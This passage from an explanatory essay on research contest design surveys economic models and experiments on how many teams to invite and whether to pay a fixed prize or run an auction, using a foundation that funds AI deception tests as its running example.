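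Ozdenoren and Erkurt prove a general version of this. For any search depth and any number of teams, there is a Pareto distribution with a tail heavy enough that the sponsor should invite more teams than that. Their proof uses tails so heavy that the average is nearly infinite, so it doesn't show how heavy the tail needs to be. In the foundation's case a much milder tail is sufficient, because each team makes only ten draws, which is very few given what the result is worth.

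A sponsor can improve a contest by inviting more teams or by giving each team more time. On the Pareto distribution in the table, a foundation with two teams and time for two draws each has an expected best result of 3.6. Inviting eight more teams would raise this to 7.9, while giving the original two teams time for ten draws each would raise it to 7.5. If good teams are hard to find, extending the deadline may be easier.

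### The prize depends on the tail

The sponsor also has to choose a prize, and the best one depends heavily on the distribution of results. Ozdenoren and Erkurt show that adding the same amount to the value of every result leaves the best prize unchanged, because the sponsor would get that amount with or without more search. A heavier upper tail raises the best prize, and for Pareto distributions the best prize grows without limit as the tail gets heavier.

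Suppose two teams can make unlimited draws at $10,000 each, and the average draw is again worth $1.5 million. If values are uniform between $0 and $3 million, the best prize for the foundation is about $141,000. If they follow the Pareto distribution, the best prize is $50 million.

No foundation should offer $50 million based on this calculation. It depends on results so rare that the foundation will never have seen one, and it assumes that their value keeps growing without limit. But the two answers differ by a factor of more than 300 even though the average result is worth the same in both cases, so asking experts how valuable a *typical* result would be tells a sponsor almost nothing about the right prize. The sponsor would learn more by asking how valuable the best result in a hundred or a thousand attempts might be, even if the answers are vague.

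### What the model leaves out

All teams in these models are equally able and draw from the same distribution, so a third team can't have an idea that the other two would never have had. Bossard, Moeller and Roux think the true value of innovation tournaments lies in such ideas, which small businesses and individual innovators can contribute. If they are right, the advantage of two teams over ten when draws are unlimited, which is only 5 per cent, could easily disappear. Unequal ability would also bring back the problem of finding the best two.

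The models also leave out learning. In them, a team's tenth attempt is no better than its first, although in practice a group that has built nine poor deception tests probably knows more about how to build the tenth. Such learning favours a few teams that search for a long time. But a group may also try its most promising ideas first, so that its tenth attempt is worse, and then it is better to fund a new team's first attempt. The models also assume that teams don't learn from one another. Ozdenoren and Erkurt point out that when teams can, each has a reason to wait and let others pay for the experiments. In AI safety, where many groups publish as they go, a team might well save its money until a rival has reported which kind of probe fails.

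A team also has to know what counts as a top 2 per cent result before it can hold out for one. Taylor assumes that every team knows the distribution of results, and Fullerton and colleagues acknowledge that it would be more realistic to assume teams don't. In a new field, a team may stop at a mediocre test because it doesn't know how much better a test could be, or spend its whole budget looking for a better one that doesn't exist.

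Finally, the theory assumes that a team can gain only the prize. Ozdenoren and Erkurt note that this fails for AI laboratories tuning model architectures, because a laboratory's earnings depend on the quality of its result and more than one laboratory can profit. Similarly, a developer that wants a deception test for its own models might keep searching after finding an entry good enough to win, and it could still use the test if it lost.

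## Theory: how luck and parallel attempts change the number

The case for funding several teams at once is older than the theory of contests. It comes from military research in the 1950s, when a sponsor could order competing prototypes and pay for each one. Without a prize, rivals don't discourage each other, so the sponsor only has to compare the cost of another attempt with how much it improves the best result.

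### Ordering several prototypes

Nelson (1959) studied this problem for the US Air Force at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. In *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, he argues that parallel projects make most sense when the advance sought is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the finished system. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) goes through the numerical example from Nelson's 1961 article.

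An air force wants a new fighter. A prototype costs $10 million and takes 20 months. It has a 40 per cent chance of being a good design, which costs another $50 million and takes another 20 months to finish. Otherwise, finishing it costs another $100 million and takes another 50 months. If the air force orders several prototypes at once, it can choose a good one to finish if there is one.

With one prototype, the expected total cost is $90 million and the expected time is 58 months. With two, the cost falls to $88 million and the time to 50.8 months. The second prototype matters only if the first is bad and the second is good, which has a probability of 24 per cent. It then saves $50 million, which averages out to $12 million, and it costs $10 million. A third prototype saves only $7.2 million on average, less than it costs, but it also shortens the project by about 4.3 months. If a month's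 delay costs $1 million, as Nelson assumes, three prototypes are best.

Scherer objects that the air force could also build its prototypes one after another and stop at the first good one. Building up to three this way costs $80.4 million on average, less than any of the parallel plans, but takes 65.7 months. Ordering two at once is therefore better only if a month's delay costs more than about $500,000. In Scherer's own calculations, spreading the attempts over two rounds is much more profitable than making them all at once, while a third and fourth round add little. A research sponsor could invite a few teams first, and more only if none succeeds.

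It can be hard to pick the best approach in advance and fund only that, as Scherer's account of the atomic bomb programme shows. In 1942 the US authorities were supporting five ways of producing fissionable material, each expected to cost about $100 million. Centrifuges had been among the favourites in December 1941, but the authorities cancelled the centrifuge plant less than a year later.

### When to stop adding attempts

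Dahan and Mendelson (2001), in *An Extreme-Value Model of Concept Testing*, study a firm that pays to test several product concepts and wants the most profitable one. Their model also applies to any sponsor that uses only the best result.

Let F(x) again be the probability that one draw falls below x. An extra draw lifts the best result past the level x if all n earlier draws fell short of x and the new one doesn't, which has probability F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x)). Adding this up over all levels gives the expected improvement,

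∫F(x)ⁿ(1 − F(x))dx.

The sponsor should add draws until the next one is worth less than it costs. F(x)ⁿ shrinks as n grows, so each draw is worth less than the one before, and no draw after that point will be worth its cost either.

How fast the improvement shrinks depends on the upper tail. The nth draw adds b/(n(n + 1)) if values are spread evenly between 0 and b. It adds s/n if values are exponential with average s, a distribution whose upper tail has no limit but thins quickly. It adds the expected best of n divided by 2n if values follow the Pareto distribution of the opening table. The next table applies these formulas to the foundation's deception test, with an average draw worth $1.5 million in every row.

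| Value of one draw | Draws at $200,000 each | Total spent | Draws at $40,000 each | Total spent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform | 3 | $0.6 million | 8 | $0.3 million |
| Exponential | 7 | $1.4 million | 37 | $1.5 million |
| Pareto | 11 | $2.2 million | 276 | $11.0 million |

When draws become cheaper, the foundation should make more of them in every case. But its total spending should fall if values are uniform, stay about the same if they are exponential, and rise fivefold if they are Pareto. Dahan and Mendelson also find that the effect of cheaper tests on total spending depends on the shape of the tail. If AI tools make it cheaper to test ideas in safety research, the right budget could therefore be smaller or much larger.

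Scherer reports that the most profitable tenth of innovations earned 48 to 93 per cent of profits in the samples studied, and that the distribution is usually close to lognormal. A lognormal tail is heavier than an exponential tail and lighter than a Pareto tail. Even with good records, a sponsor would struggle to tell how heavy the tail is. When Scherer drew 40 sets of 100 payoffs from the same lognormal distribution, the largest payoff in a set ranged from about $58,000 to more than $1 million.

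### When open entry can win

A contest sponsor can't simply order more attempts at a problem, because teams decide how hard to work. *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving* (Terwiesch and Xu, 2008) combines that decision with the value of parallel attempts. Its motivating example is companies that post scientific problems on InnoCentive, an intermediary that then had about 95,000 registered problem solvers.

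In their model, a team's result depends on its expertise, its effort and luck. They solve it for three types of project:

- In an *expertise-based project*, luck plays no part and teams differ in ability. An example is adapting a production process to a new site.
- In an *ideation project*, equally able teams each submit one entry without knowing how much the sponsor will like it. An example is designing a new kind of ring binder.
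- In a *trial-and-error project*, equally able teams run experiments and submit their best result. An example is finding a pill that reduces grey hair.

A deception test is closest to a trial-and-error project if teams can measure how well their tests work. If they can't tell what the foundation will find convincing, it is more like an ideation project.

Take the ideation project first. An effort of e adds θ ln e to the result, so doubling the effort always adds 0.69θ. Luck follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer upper tail, and μ measures its spread. Each team's effort is proportional to (n − 1)/n², and the expected best result is a constant plus

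θ ln((n − 1)/n²) + μ ln n.

The first term is the discouragement effect. Going from two teams to ten cuts each team's effort by 64 per cent, which lowers the result by 1.02θ. The second term is the parallel-path effect. It raises the result by 1.61μ, because the best of ten strokes of luck is better than the best of two.

Terwiesch and Xu conclude that open entry is always best for ideation projects if the sponsor cares only about the best result. This holds even when θ is larger than μ and the expected best result would eventually fall as n grows, because teams stop entering before that happens. With n teams, each can break even only if μ is at least θ(n − 1)/n, and whenever that is true, the nth team has improved the expected best result. A contest with open entry may still be small. If θ is 1.25 times μ, for example, there is room for only five teams.

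In a trial-and-error project, effort consists of draws, and teams make as many draws as in Fullerton and McAfee's contest. The total rises with the number of teams, so open entry is best here too. But unlimited teams make only twice as many draws in total as two teams, and this doubling raises the expected best result by 0.69μ. Five teams provide about two-thirds of that gain, and ten provide 85 per cent.

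Terwiesch and Xu also find that the sponsor should charge no entry fee for ideation and trial-and-error projects. For trial-and-error projects, this fits Fullerton and McAfee's results only if taking part costs the teams nothing. In that case, the sponsor pays the same for a given number of draws whether it charges two teams a fee or admits very many teams for free.

Each extra team usually also costs the sponsor something, because someone has to find it and judge its entry. If that cost is s per team, the best number of teams is roughly √(μ/s) for a trial-and-error project and (μ − θ)/s for an ideation project. With μ at $500,000, θ at $200,000 and s at $20,000, the best number is about 5 for trial and error and about 15 for ideation. The ideation number is higher because each extra team brings an entry nobody else would have submitted, while an extra team in a trial-and-error project mostly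 replaces draws the others would have made.

Terwiesch and Xu show that open entry is not the best choice for any of the three project types when the sponsor cares about the average quality of all entries. A funder collecting labelled examples of deception cares about the total rather than the average, so this result doesn't directly apply.

### Able teams may work harder

Terwiesch and Xu's claim that every team reduces its effort when more teams enter is wrong for expertise-based projects. Their formula for effort implies that every team earns zero profit on average, whatever its ability. But a more able team could match a weaker team's result with less effort and win just as often, so it must earn more.

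In *Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers*, Körpeoğlu and Cho corrected the theory and showed that very able teams may work harder when more rivals enter, because the best rival result is likely to be better.

Suppose ability is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, θ is 0.5, and each team knows only its own ability. In the model, the most able team possible then spends 43 per cent of the prize on effort with one rival, 57 per cent with two, and 83 per cent with nine. A team of middling ability spends 32 per cent with one rival, 18 per cent with two, and almost nothing with nine.

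A sponsor who wants the best result may therefore lose less from a crowded contest than the fall in average effort suggests, because the teams that give up were unlikely to win. Lakhani, Boudreau and Menietti found a similar split between the highest-skilled contestants and most others (*Performance Responses To Competition Across Skill-Levels In Rank Order Tournaments*).

### The shape of luck

When teams are equally able, effort need not fall as more of them enter. Ryvkin and Drugov (2020), in *The shape of luck and competition in winner-take-all tournaments*, study contests in which a team's result is its effort plus luck, and show that the effect of adding teams on effort depends on how luck is distributed.

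A little extra effort changes who wins only if a team would otherwise have tied with its best rival. Let f be the density of luck, which shows how likely values near each level are. The luckiest of n − 1 rivals has density (n − 1)F(x)ⁿ⁻²f(x) at the level x, and the team's own luck has density f(x) there. Multiplying the two and adding up over all levels gives the marginal incentive, which is the increase in the chance of winning per unit of extra effort:

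(n − 1)∫F(x)ⁿ⁻²f(x)²dx.

A team's incentive to work depends on the average probability density of luck at the level of its luckiest rival. Adding rivals raises that level. If the density increases at higher levels of luck, each team works harder as the number of teams grows, and if it decreases, each team works less.

Total effort depends on the *hazard rate*, f(x)/(1 − F(x)), which is the density of luck at x among teams whose luck is at least x. Ryvkin and Drugov show that n times the marginal incentive equals the average hazard rate at the luck of the second-luckiest of the n teams. If the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, each team's effort is proportional to its marginal incentive. Total effort then grows with the number of teams if the hazard rate rises with x, and shrinks if the hazard rate falls.

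| Distribution of luck | Marginal incentive for one team | Total for n teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exponential, reversed in sign | (n − 1)/n | n − 1 |
| Uniform, width 1 | 1 | n |
| Exponential | 1/n | 1 |
| Heavy tail, P(X > x) = 1/(1 + x) | 2/(n(n + 1)) | 2/(n + 1) |

In the first row, most teams end up close to a ceiling and a few fall far below it, as might happen when a problem has a standard method that usually works. With many rivals, at least one will almost certainly be near the ceiling, so a small improvement can easily decide the contest. Going from two teams to ten raises each team's incentive from 0.5 to 0.9.

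The rows differ because adding teams changes the gap between the luckiest team and the runner-up in different ways. The gap shrinks with uniform luck, stays the same on average with exponential luck, and grows with heavy-tailed luck. As it grows, a little more effort becomes less likely to change the winner. Total effort then falls, and Ryvkin and Drugov conclude that a sponsor who wants to maximize total effort should restrict entry.

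Gerchak and He found that when luck is symmetric, as in a normal bell curve, each team works equally hard whether there are two teams or three. Effort starts to fall only when a fourth team joins.

Adding teams can lower the expected best result before raising it again. Ryvkin and Drugov show this for Gumbel luck with a scale of one-third, a prize of 1 and an effort cost of e²/2. Leaving out average luck, which is the same for any number of teams, their formulas give an expected best result of 0.98 with two teams, 1.03 with three, 1.01 with six and 1.04 with ten. A sponsor who added teams only until the result began to fall would stop at three, although ten do slightly better and twenty reach 1.14. That gain may not be worth the cost of seventeen more teams.

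In an open contest, teams often don't know how many active rivals they have. About 40,000 teams registered for the Netflix Prize, a programming contest, but many never took part. Ryvkin and Drugov find that, for the same average number of teams, this uncertainty lowers total effort if luck has a Gumbel distribution and raises it if luck has a Pareto distribution.

### What "more random" can mean

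The advice to invite more teams when research is "more random" is ambiguous. "More random" can mean three different things, and they don't all have the same effect on the best number of teams.

More randomness can mean a wider spread of luck, with every stroke of good or bad luck multiplied by the same factor. This favours inviting more teams, because it increases the gain from an extra attempt and usually reduces the loss from discouragement, as each team's effort depends less on how many rivals it has. The sponsor isn't necessarily better off, since teams also work less when luck matters more. Ryvkin and Drugov show that, with two to four teams and uniformly distributed luck, widening the spread first lowers the expected best result and then raises it.

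Extra teams help only to the extent that luck differs between teams. If a deception test is much harder to build than expected, every team does worse, and adding another doesn't help. For normally distributed results with a correlation of 0.75 between teams, the gain from extra teams is half what it would be if the results were independent.

Randomness can also mean a heavier upper tail. This can justify inviting many more teams if the sponsor wants the best result, but it doesn't make every extra team more valuable. If an average draw is worth $1.5 million, the third draw adds $250,000 when values are uniform, $500,000 when they are exponential and $400,000 when they are Pareto. Each draw adds more under the Pareto distribution than under the exponential only from the fifth draw onward. The tenth draw adds about $27,000 under the uniform distribution, $150,000 under the exponential and $213,000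 under the Pareto.

A heavy tail also makes effort fall faster as teams join, but this may matter little for the best result. Suppose luck follows the Pareto distribution in the opening table, effort e costs e²/2 and the prize is 0.4. Going from two teams to ten cuts each team's effort from 0.32 to 0.03, while the luckiest team's luck rises from 2.67 to 5.68 on average. (The formula for effort no longer holds if the prize is much larger.) So a heavy tail can favor inviting ten teams if the sponsor wants one excellent result, but two if it wants the most total effort.

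Finally, randomness can mean that effort has less influence on the result. In Terwiesch and Xu's ideation projects, this means a smaller θ, which favours more teams because the sponsor loses less when teams work less. In their trial-and-error projects, effort consists of draws, so its influence can't be separated from the spread of luck. If μ is smaller there, an extra draw adds less, so the sponsor should invite fewer teams.

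Effort can also have less influence because judges make mistakes, so the winning entry may only look like the best. If true quality and judging errors are normally distributed, and the cost of effort rises with its square, judging errors reduce the gain from extra attempts and the loss from discouragement by the same factor. The cost of inviting a team doesn't change, so the sponsor should invite fewer teams.

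If the errors vary as much as true quality does, that factor is 0.71. In the earlier example with a standard deviation of $500,000, the parallel-path gain from inviting ten teams instead of five then falls from about $190,000 to about $130,000. This matters for deception tests, which are hard to judge. A foundation that can't reliably tell a good test from a poor one may gain more from improving its judging than from inviting more teams.

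## Theory: when a fixed prize beats an auction

In the opening example, where two teams make one draw each, a fixed prize leaves the foundation $1.6 million and an auction without entry fees leaves it $1 million. In the best-known theoretical result on this choice, however, the auction does better. The results differ because the winner's price pays mostly for effort in some contests and for luck in others.

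### Without luck, the auction wins

In the published 2003 version of their paper, Che and Gale show that the best of a large class of contests is an auction between two teams. They assume that teams can't earn anything by marketing their results and that the sponsor can't collect money from teams in advance. They also leave out luck, as Ding and Wolfstetter point out, so a team's effort fully determines the quality of its work.

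For example, suppose two equally able teams compete, quality equals effort, and effort e costs e²/2, all in millions of dollars. Neither team can choose a predictable level of effort, because its rival would then do slightly more and win. Each team therefore picks its effort at random, and competition reduces the average profit from each level it might pick to zero.

With a fixed prize P, an effort of e breaks even only if it wins with probability e²/(2P). The better of the two results is then worth 0.8√(2P) on average. The sponsor does best with a prize of 0.32, which makes the better result worth 0.64 on average and leaves the sponsor 0.32 after paying the prize.

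In an auction, a team that improves its result can raise its price by the same amount without making its offer less attractive. It collects the increase only if it wins, so it keeps improving the result until the cost of a further small improvement equals the value of that improvement times its chance of winning. In equilibrium, the value of each team's result is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and each team asks for half of that value. The better result is worth 0.67 on average, of which the sponsor keeps 0.33 after paying the winner.

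The auction does better because a fixed prize pays the same for a narrow win as for a wide one, so teams spend money on overtaking each other even when this hardly improves the best result. In the auction, a team earns more the further ahead it is. But the sponsor gains only 4 per cent by using the auction. Neither type of contest leaves the teams any rent in this example, so the gain comes entirely from better incentives.

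Adding a third equal team to the auction lowers the sponsor's share to 0.30. Each team then wins less often and usually puts in less effort, and more of the total effort goes into results the sponsor doesn't buy.

When one team is more efficient than the other, Che and Gale find that the sponsor should handicap the more efficient team. If the first team's effort costs half as much as before, the sponsor's share falls from 0.33 to 0.28. The weaker team gives up 71 per cent of the time, so the stronger one can ask for about 1.4 or more and makes an average profit of 0.5.

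The sponsor can limit the price that the stronger team may ask. With a limit of about 0.086, that team only breaks even, the weaker team competes again, and the sponsor's share rises to 0.36. This is better for the sponsor than two equal teams, but it wastes the stronger team's ability, because that team's result is worth at most 0.6 instead of at least 1.4. A foundation that wants safety research done, and doesn't much mind if a good group makes money from it, should be wary of such a limit.

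The advice also depends on the form of the contest. Fu and Wu study contests in which a team's chance of winning depends on its share of total effort, and they find that evening out the teams' chances isn't generally optimal.

### When the auction pays for luck

Schöttner (2005), in *Fixed-prize tournaments versus first-price auctions in innovation contests*, reintroduces luck in a model with two identical teams and a sponsor who can't charge entry fees. Schöttner shows that the sponsor may prefer a fixed prize when luck matters a great deal, because the auction may leave the teams with higher rents.

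To see how large the effect can be, suppose the value of a team's result is its effort plus its luck. Effort e again costs e²/2, and each team also pays 0.05 to take part. The difference between the two teams' luck is normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation s. A value of zero is what a team with average luck would produce without effort.

In the auction, as in the opening example, the winner's price on average equals its lead over the other team. Extra effort raises a team's lead by the same amount, but the team is paid for it only if it wins, which happens half the time. Each team therefore adds effort until a further unit would cost 0.5, so e = 0.5 however large s is.

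The average lead is 0.80s. Each team wins half the time, so it collects 0.40s on average, out of which it covers 0.125 for effort and 0.05 for taking part. The sponsor gets the better result but pays the winner the lead, which leaves the sponsor with the value of the worse result, on average 0.5 − 0.40s. As luck matters more, the teams' rents grow and the sponsor's share shrinks.

With a fixed prize P, a little more effort again matters only in a near tie. The density of the difference in luck at zero is 0.40/s, so each team chooses e = 0.40P/s. If s is larger than 0.40, an extra dollar of prize buys less than a dollar of quality. The sponsor should then choose the smallest prize that covers the teams' costs, which satisfies

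P/2 = e²/2 + 0.05.

The better result is worth e + 0.40s on average. The table gives the outcome for two values of s.

| | Auction, s = 0.5 | Prize, s = 0.5 | Auction, s = 1.0 | Prize, s = 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Effort per team | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Average value of the better result | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| Average payment | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rent per team | 0.02 | 0 | 0.22 | 0 |
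| Left for the sponsor | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.34 |

A fixed prize and an auction are equally good for the sponsor when s is about 0.68. Above that, the prize is better, even though the teams put in little effort. The sponsor is mostly paying the two teams to enter with an idea, and takes the better idea.

Like Schöttner's setting, the example has two identical teams, random results and no entry fees. The normal distribution, the cost of effort and the cost of taking part are additional assumptions. The cost of taking part matters little, since without it the prize would overtake the auction when the amount of luck is about 0.63. But the formulas can't be used for very small amounts of luck. Below about 0.44, teams in the auction would no longer cover their costs, and below 0.40 they would vary their effort at random, as in Che and Gale's setting.

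The auction produces better research in both cases. The value of the better result minus the teams' costs is 0.35 under the auction and 0.18 under the prize when s is 0.5, and 0.55 and 0.34 when s is 1.0. A company buying an innovation would count the teams' rents as a loss, but a foundation may not if the winning group would spend the money on more safety research.

*Procurement Mechanisms when Signals about Quality are Observable* also compares the two forms, and assumes that the sponsor and all the teams see the same imperfect signal of each result's quality. Teams always invest more under the auction, as in the table. The sponsor may still prefer the fixed prize if quality is highly random or if more precise measurement is expensive.

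Imprecise judging can remove most of the auction's advantage even when luck is moderate. Suppose s is 0.5 and the judges' errors vary as much as luck does. A sensible sponsor then treats only half of any apparent lead as real. Extra effort therefore raises the winner's price by only half as much, and the teams' effort in the auction falls from 0.5 to 0.25. The sponsor's share drops from 0.30 to 0.11 in the auction and from 0.18 to 0.10 with the best fixed prize. The quality of the judging may then matter more than the choice between an auction and a fixed prize.

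### Entry fees and luck that teams pay for

Both forms give the same result in the example if the sponsor can charge entry fees. With s at 1.0, a prize of 1.25 gets each team to make an effort of 0.5, just as the auction does. The teams' rents are larger than in the auction, but the sponsor can take them back through a larger fee, so it keeps 0.55 either way.

Giebe finds a similar equivalence when teams differ in ability and the sponsor auctions the places in the contest. In the equilibria he studies, the teams make the same effort and the sponsor earns the same profit whether it then pays a fixed prize or holds a first-price auction. He doesn't analyse other equilibria, which he considers less plausible, so his result doesn't prove that the two forms are always equally profitable.

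The reason is easiest to see if all teams start from nothing. In the auction, a team's average earnings equal what its draws add to the best result. It therefore keeps drawing until another draw would add less than it costs, as the sponsor would want if it paid the costs itself. A fixed prize leads to the same number of draws only if the sponsor sets it at the right amount.

Suppose three teams can buy draws at $30,000 each, and a draw is equally likely to be worth any amount up to $3 million. In the auction, each team makes three draws and the winner's price averages $386,000. With a fixed prize of $405,000, they make the same nine draws. In both cases, the best result is worth $2.7 million on average and the draws cost $270,000, so the sponsor keeps $2.43 million if it can recover the teams' rents.

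In the same model, a heavy tail can favour the auction even though luck plays a much larger part, which limits what one can conclude from Schöttner's result. If the foundation can't charge for entry, it keeps about $2.31 million from either the auction or the best fixed prize. If the draws instead follow the Pareto distribution of the opening table, with the same average value of $1.5 million, it keeps about $13.2 million from the auction and $9.8 million from the best fixed prize.

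The results differ because in the example with effort plus luck, every team gets its luck by taking part, which costs 0.05. When teams have to buy each draw, the chance of a very high price leads them to buy more draws. In the Pareto case, the winner's price averages about $16.2 million, but the teams spend $14.7 million on draws, so little of it is rent. With the best fixed prize, they spend only two-thirds of what the sponsor pays.

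A sponsor should therefore ask whether teams can improve their chances of a very good result by doing more work. The case for a fixed prize is strong if each team will submit one idea whose quality nobody can predict, but much weaker if teams can run many experiments, pick the best result, and afford to do so. A team that can afford only three experiments can't respond to a possible price of $16 million as the model assumes.

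### Teams that refuse to submit

Another weakness of a fixed prize is that the team with the best result has the most reason not to claim it. In the 1860s, the firm Phelan & Collander offered $10,000 for a substitute for ivory in billiard balls. The offer led John Wesley Hyatt to develop celluloid. But as Ding and Wolfstetter recount, he patented it in 1869 instead of claiming the prize, and licensed it for products ranging from film to dental plates.

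Their model covers a narrower case, in which only the sponsor has a use for the result and the sponsor can't credibly refuse to bargain with a team that bypasses the contest. If one team submits its result and the other holds back a better one, the sponsor buys the better one for half the difference in value between the two.

In the opening example, the foundation offers $400,000, and each team's test is worth up to $3 million. Suppose one team finds that its test is worth the full $3 million. The other team's test is worth $1.5 million on average, so the first team can expect $750,000 from bargaining. The foundation must raise the prize to $750,000 to be sure of getting every test through the contest, which leaves it $1.25 million instead of $1.6 million.

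A team that has entered the auction has no reason to bypass it, because the auction pays the whole lead and bargaining only half. But a team could skip the $300,000 entry fee, do the research anyway and bargain if its test turned out better. This would earn it $250,000 on average, $50,000 more than the research costs, whereas a team that pays the fee only breaks even. The foundation therefore has to lower the fee to $250,000, which leaves it $1.5 million. A prize of $750,000 with an entry fee of $125,000 leaves it the same amount.

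Ding and Wolfstetter's main result is that the best fixed-prize tournament always does at least as well as the best auction, and sometimes better. In some cases, even a prize without entry fees beats an auction with them. A sponsor that charges a fee has to persuade teams to pay for the option of submitting and then to submit, which can cost more than offering a larger prize with free entry.

The threat of bypass doesn't help the prize in every comparison. If the foundation can't charge any fees, the prize's advantage over the auction in the example shrinks from $600,000 to $250,000.

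Academic groups that publish their work can't make this threat, since the foundation can read the test for free. A company that could sell its test to AI developers is closer to Hyatt's position.

### When teams choose their approach

The form of payment can affect which approach teams try, as well as how hard they work. Letina and Schmutzler model a contest between two equally able teams that each choose an approach, represented by a point on a line. One point is ideal, but nobody knows which until the research is done. The further an approach lies from that point, the less its result is worth. All approaches cost the same, and a team that joins the contest can't shirk. Everyone sees both results before the teams name their prices.

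For a deception test, one end of the line might stand for methods that read a model's internal activity and the other for methods that only question the model. Suppose the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere on the line, a perfect test is worth $3 million, and an approach at the wrong end is worth $1.6 million less. The research costs each team $200,000.

With a fixed prize, both teams choose the middle, because the team closer to the ideal point wins and each can improve its chances by moving towards its rival until they meet. The result is worth $2.6 million on average. A prize of $400,000 covers the teams' costs, so the foundation keeps $2.2 million, but the second team adds no value because it takes the same approach as the first.

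In an auction, the winning team is paid the amount by which its test is worth more than its rival's, so each team gains by being good where the other is bad. The teams choose positions a quarter of the way from each end, which also maximizes the expected value of the better test. That value now averages $2.8 million. But two tests this different often differ greatly in value, so the winner's price averages $600,000, and the foundation again keeps $2.2 million.

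If the research cost $100,000 per team, the foundation could cut the prize to $200,000 and keep $2.4 million. If it cost $300,000, the foundation would keep $2.0 million with the prize. The auction would leave it $2.2 million in both cases. This fits Letina and Schmutzler's finding that the sponsor prefers a fixed prize when research is cheap, even though a fixed prize produces no variety.

They show that the sponsor does best with a third form, the *bonus tournament*, in which teams may ask only for a low price or a high one. The sponsor again buys the better bargain, so a team can get the high price only if its result is sufficiently better than its rival's.

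Suppose the low price is zero and the high price is $800,000. The teams again settle a quarter of the way from each end. If the ideal point lies in one of the outer quarters, the nearer team's test is worth $800,000 more than the other team's, and that team can ask for the high price. If the ideal point lies between the two teams, the lead is smaller and the winner gets nothing. A team that moved towards the middle would never lead by enough to earn the high price. The foundation pays $800,000 half the time, or $400,000 on average, which just covers the research. It keeps $2.4 million, more than with either of the other forms.

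A real foundation would want to pay the winner something in every case, and the model allows this through a positive low price or a subsidy to both teams. The larger difficulty is that the foundation must choose the gap between the two prices in advance, so it needs to know roughly how much better the right approach will be than the wrong one.

### When teams already have different approaches

Fixed prizes do much better in Protopappas and Rietzke's model, where each of two teams has a specialism. A team can work in its specialism at no cost, but its costs rise the further it moves away. If the specialisms are far enough apart and neither team has an advantage, a fixed prize with an entry fee gives the sponsor the best possible outcome.

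The prize still pulls both teams towards the middle, but now this can be useful. In a simple version of the model, the ideal point is equally likely to be anywhere, and costs rise with the square of the distance moved. Teams that start less than a quarter of the way in from the ends are then too specialised, and a moderate prize moves them inwards by the right amount. Teams that start closer to the middle are already too similar, and equal prizes would make them more so.

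Suppose the teams start a tenth of the way from each end, being wrong by the whole length of the line again costs $1.6 million, and moving by a twentieth of the line costs a team $8,000. The best outcome is for each team to move inwards by that distance. This takes a prize of $640,000, most of which the foundation gets back by charging each team $312,000 to enter. The move improves the expected best result by only $40,000, so without the entry fees the foundation would do better to offer no prize and use what the teams produce in their own specialisms, which the model assumes they do for free.

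When the teams' specialisms are too close, the sponsor can sometimes get more variety by offering a prize to only one team. The sponsor can use the other team's result for free, so it will pay the prize only for a sufficiently better result. This gives the team eligible for the prize a reason to try something different.

If one team is more flexible or has a more useful specialism, the sponsor would need to offer unequal prizes to get each team to adjust its approach by the right amount, but it would then sometimes buy the worse result because it is cheaper. Protopappas and Rietzke find that an auction avoids this problem and always produces the right amount of variety. The sponsor gets the full benefit only if it can set different terms for different teams, such as different entry fees. If it must treat them equally, it may prefer a fixed prize, because the auction tends to leave the teams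 larger rents.

A funder of safety research may find it easier to choose groups with different specialisms than to design payments that make similar groups take different approaches, because the choice requires only judging what each group already does.

The table shows which form each condition favours. The row on draws that teams pay for is based on the calculations above, not on a published theorem.

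| Condition | Form favoured | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No luck and no entry fees | Auction between two teams, with the stronger one handicapped | Che and Gale |
| Much luck that comes with taking part, identical teams, no entry fees | Fixed prize | Schöttner |
| Luck comes from draws that teams pay for, no entry fees | Auction if the tail is heavy; little difference if values are uniform | Calculation from Giebe's model |
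| Sponsor auctions the places in the contest | Either | Giebe |
| Precise measurement of quality is expensive | Fixed prize may be better | *Procurement Mechanisms when Signals about Quality are Observable* |
| Entry fees are possible, but teams may bypass the contest and bargain | Fixed prize, at least as good as the auction | Ding and Wolfstetter |
| Teams choose among equally costly approaches | Bonus tournament; otherwise a fixed prize if research is cheap | Letina and Schmutzler |
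| Equally strong teams with very different specialisms, entry fees possible | Fixed prize or auction | Protopappas and Rietzke |
| One specialised team has an advantage | Auction if terms can differ between teams; otherwise possibly a fixed prize | Protopappas and Rietzke |

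## Controlled experiments on numbers and payment

In real contests, outsiders rarely know how much each team spent, how lucky it was or how many rivals it expected. In a laboratory contest, researchers set the cost of effort and the distribution of luck, so they can compare what people do with what theory predicts. On average, subjects behave roughly as the theories of search and discouragement predict. But many spend more than they should, and the excess can depend on how many rivals they face.

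### Searching for a fixed prize

Fullerton and colleagues based their advice to the Pentagon on an experiment with 103 students at the University of New Mexico. The students bought draws, each a random number from 0 to 999, and the highest draw in a group won a fixed prize. They knew the cost of a draw, the size of their group and the largest number of draws allowed, and they kept any money they didn't spend. The experiment's five versions differed in the number of competitors, the search depth and the prize.

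In *An Experimental Investigation of Research Tournaments* (Fullerton and McKee, 1999), most students stopped once they had a good enough result, as Taylor predicted. Some set their standard too high and others too low, but the average was close to the prediction. Calculating the standard in Taylor's model is hard, and the students might well have followed a simpler rule. Fullerton and McKee give the example of taking a predetermined number of draws, as teams do in Fullerton and McAfee's model. In every comparison between versions of the experiment, the winning result and the share of the prize spent on research moved in the predicted direction.

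The students usually made slightly fewer draws than predicted. They tended to match or exceed the prediction only in long contests with several competitors. Fullerton and colleagues explain that in a long contest, the people who search most have time to make up for those who search least.

For example, suppose that in equilibrium contestants stop once they have a result in the top 2 per cent, but half of them wait for the top 1 per cent and half settle for the top 3. With unlimited time, the first group makes 100 draws on average and the second makes 33, so the overall average is 67 instead of 50. If each contestant can make only two draws, the same difference in standards leaves the average unchanged. Teams with unlimited draws already spend the whole prize in equilibrium, so they lose money if they do a third more research. Fullerton and colleagues warn that a sponsor could drive firms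 into bankruptcy this way.

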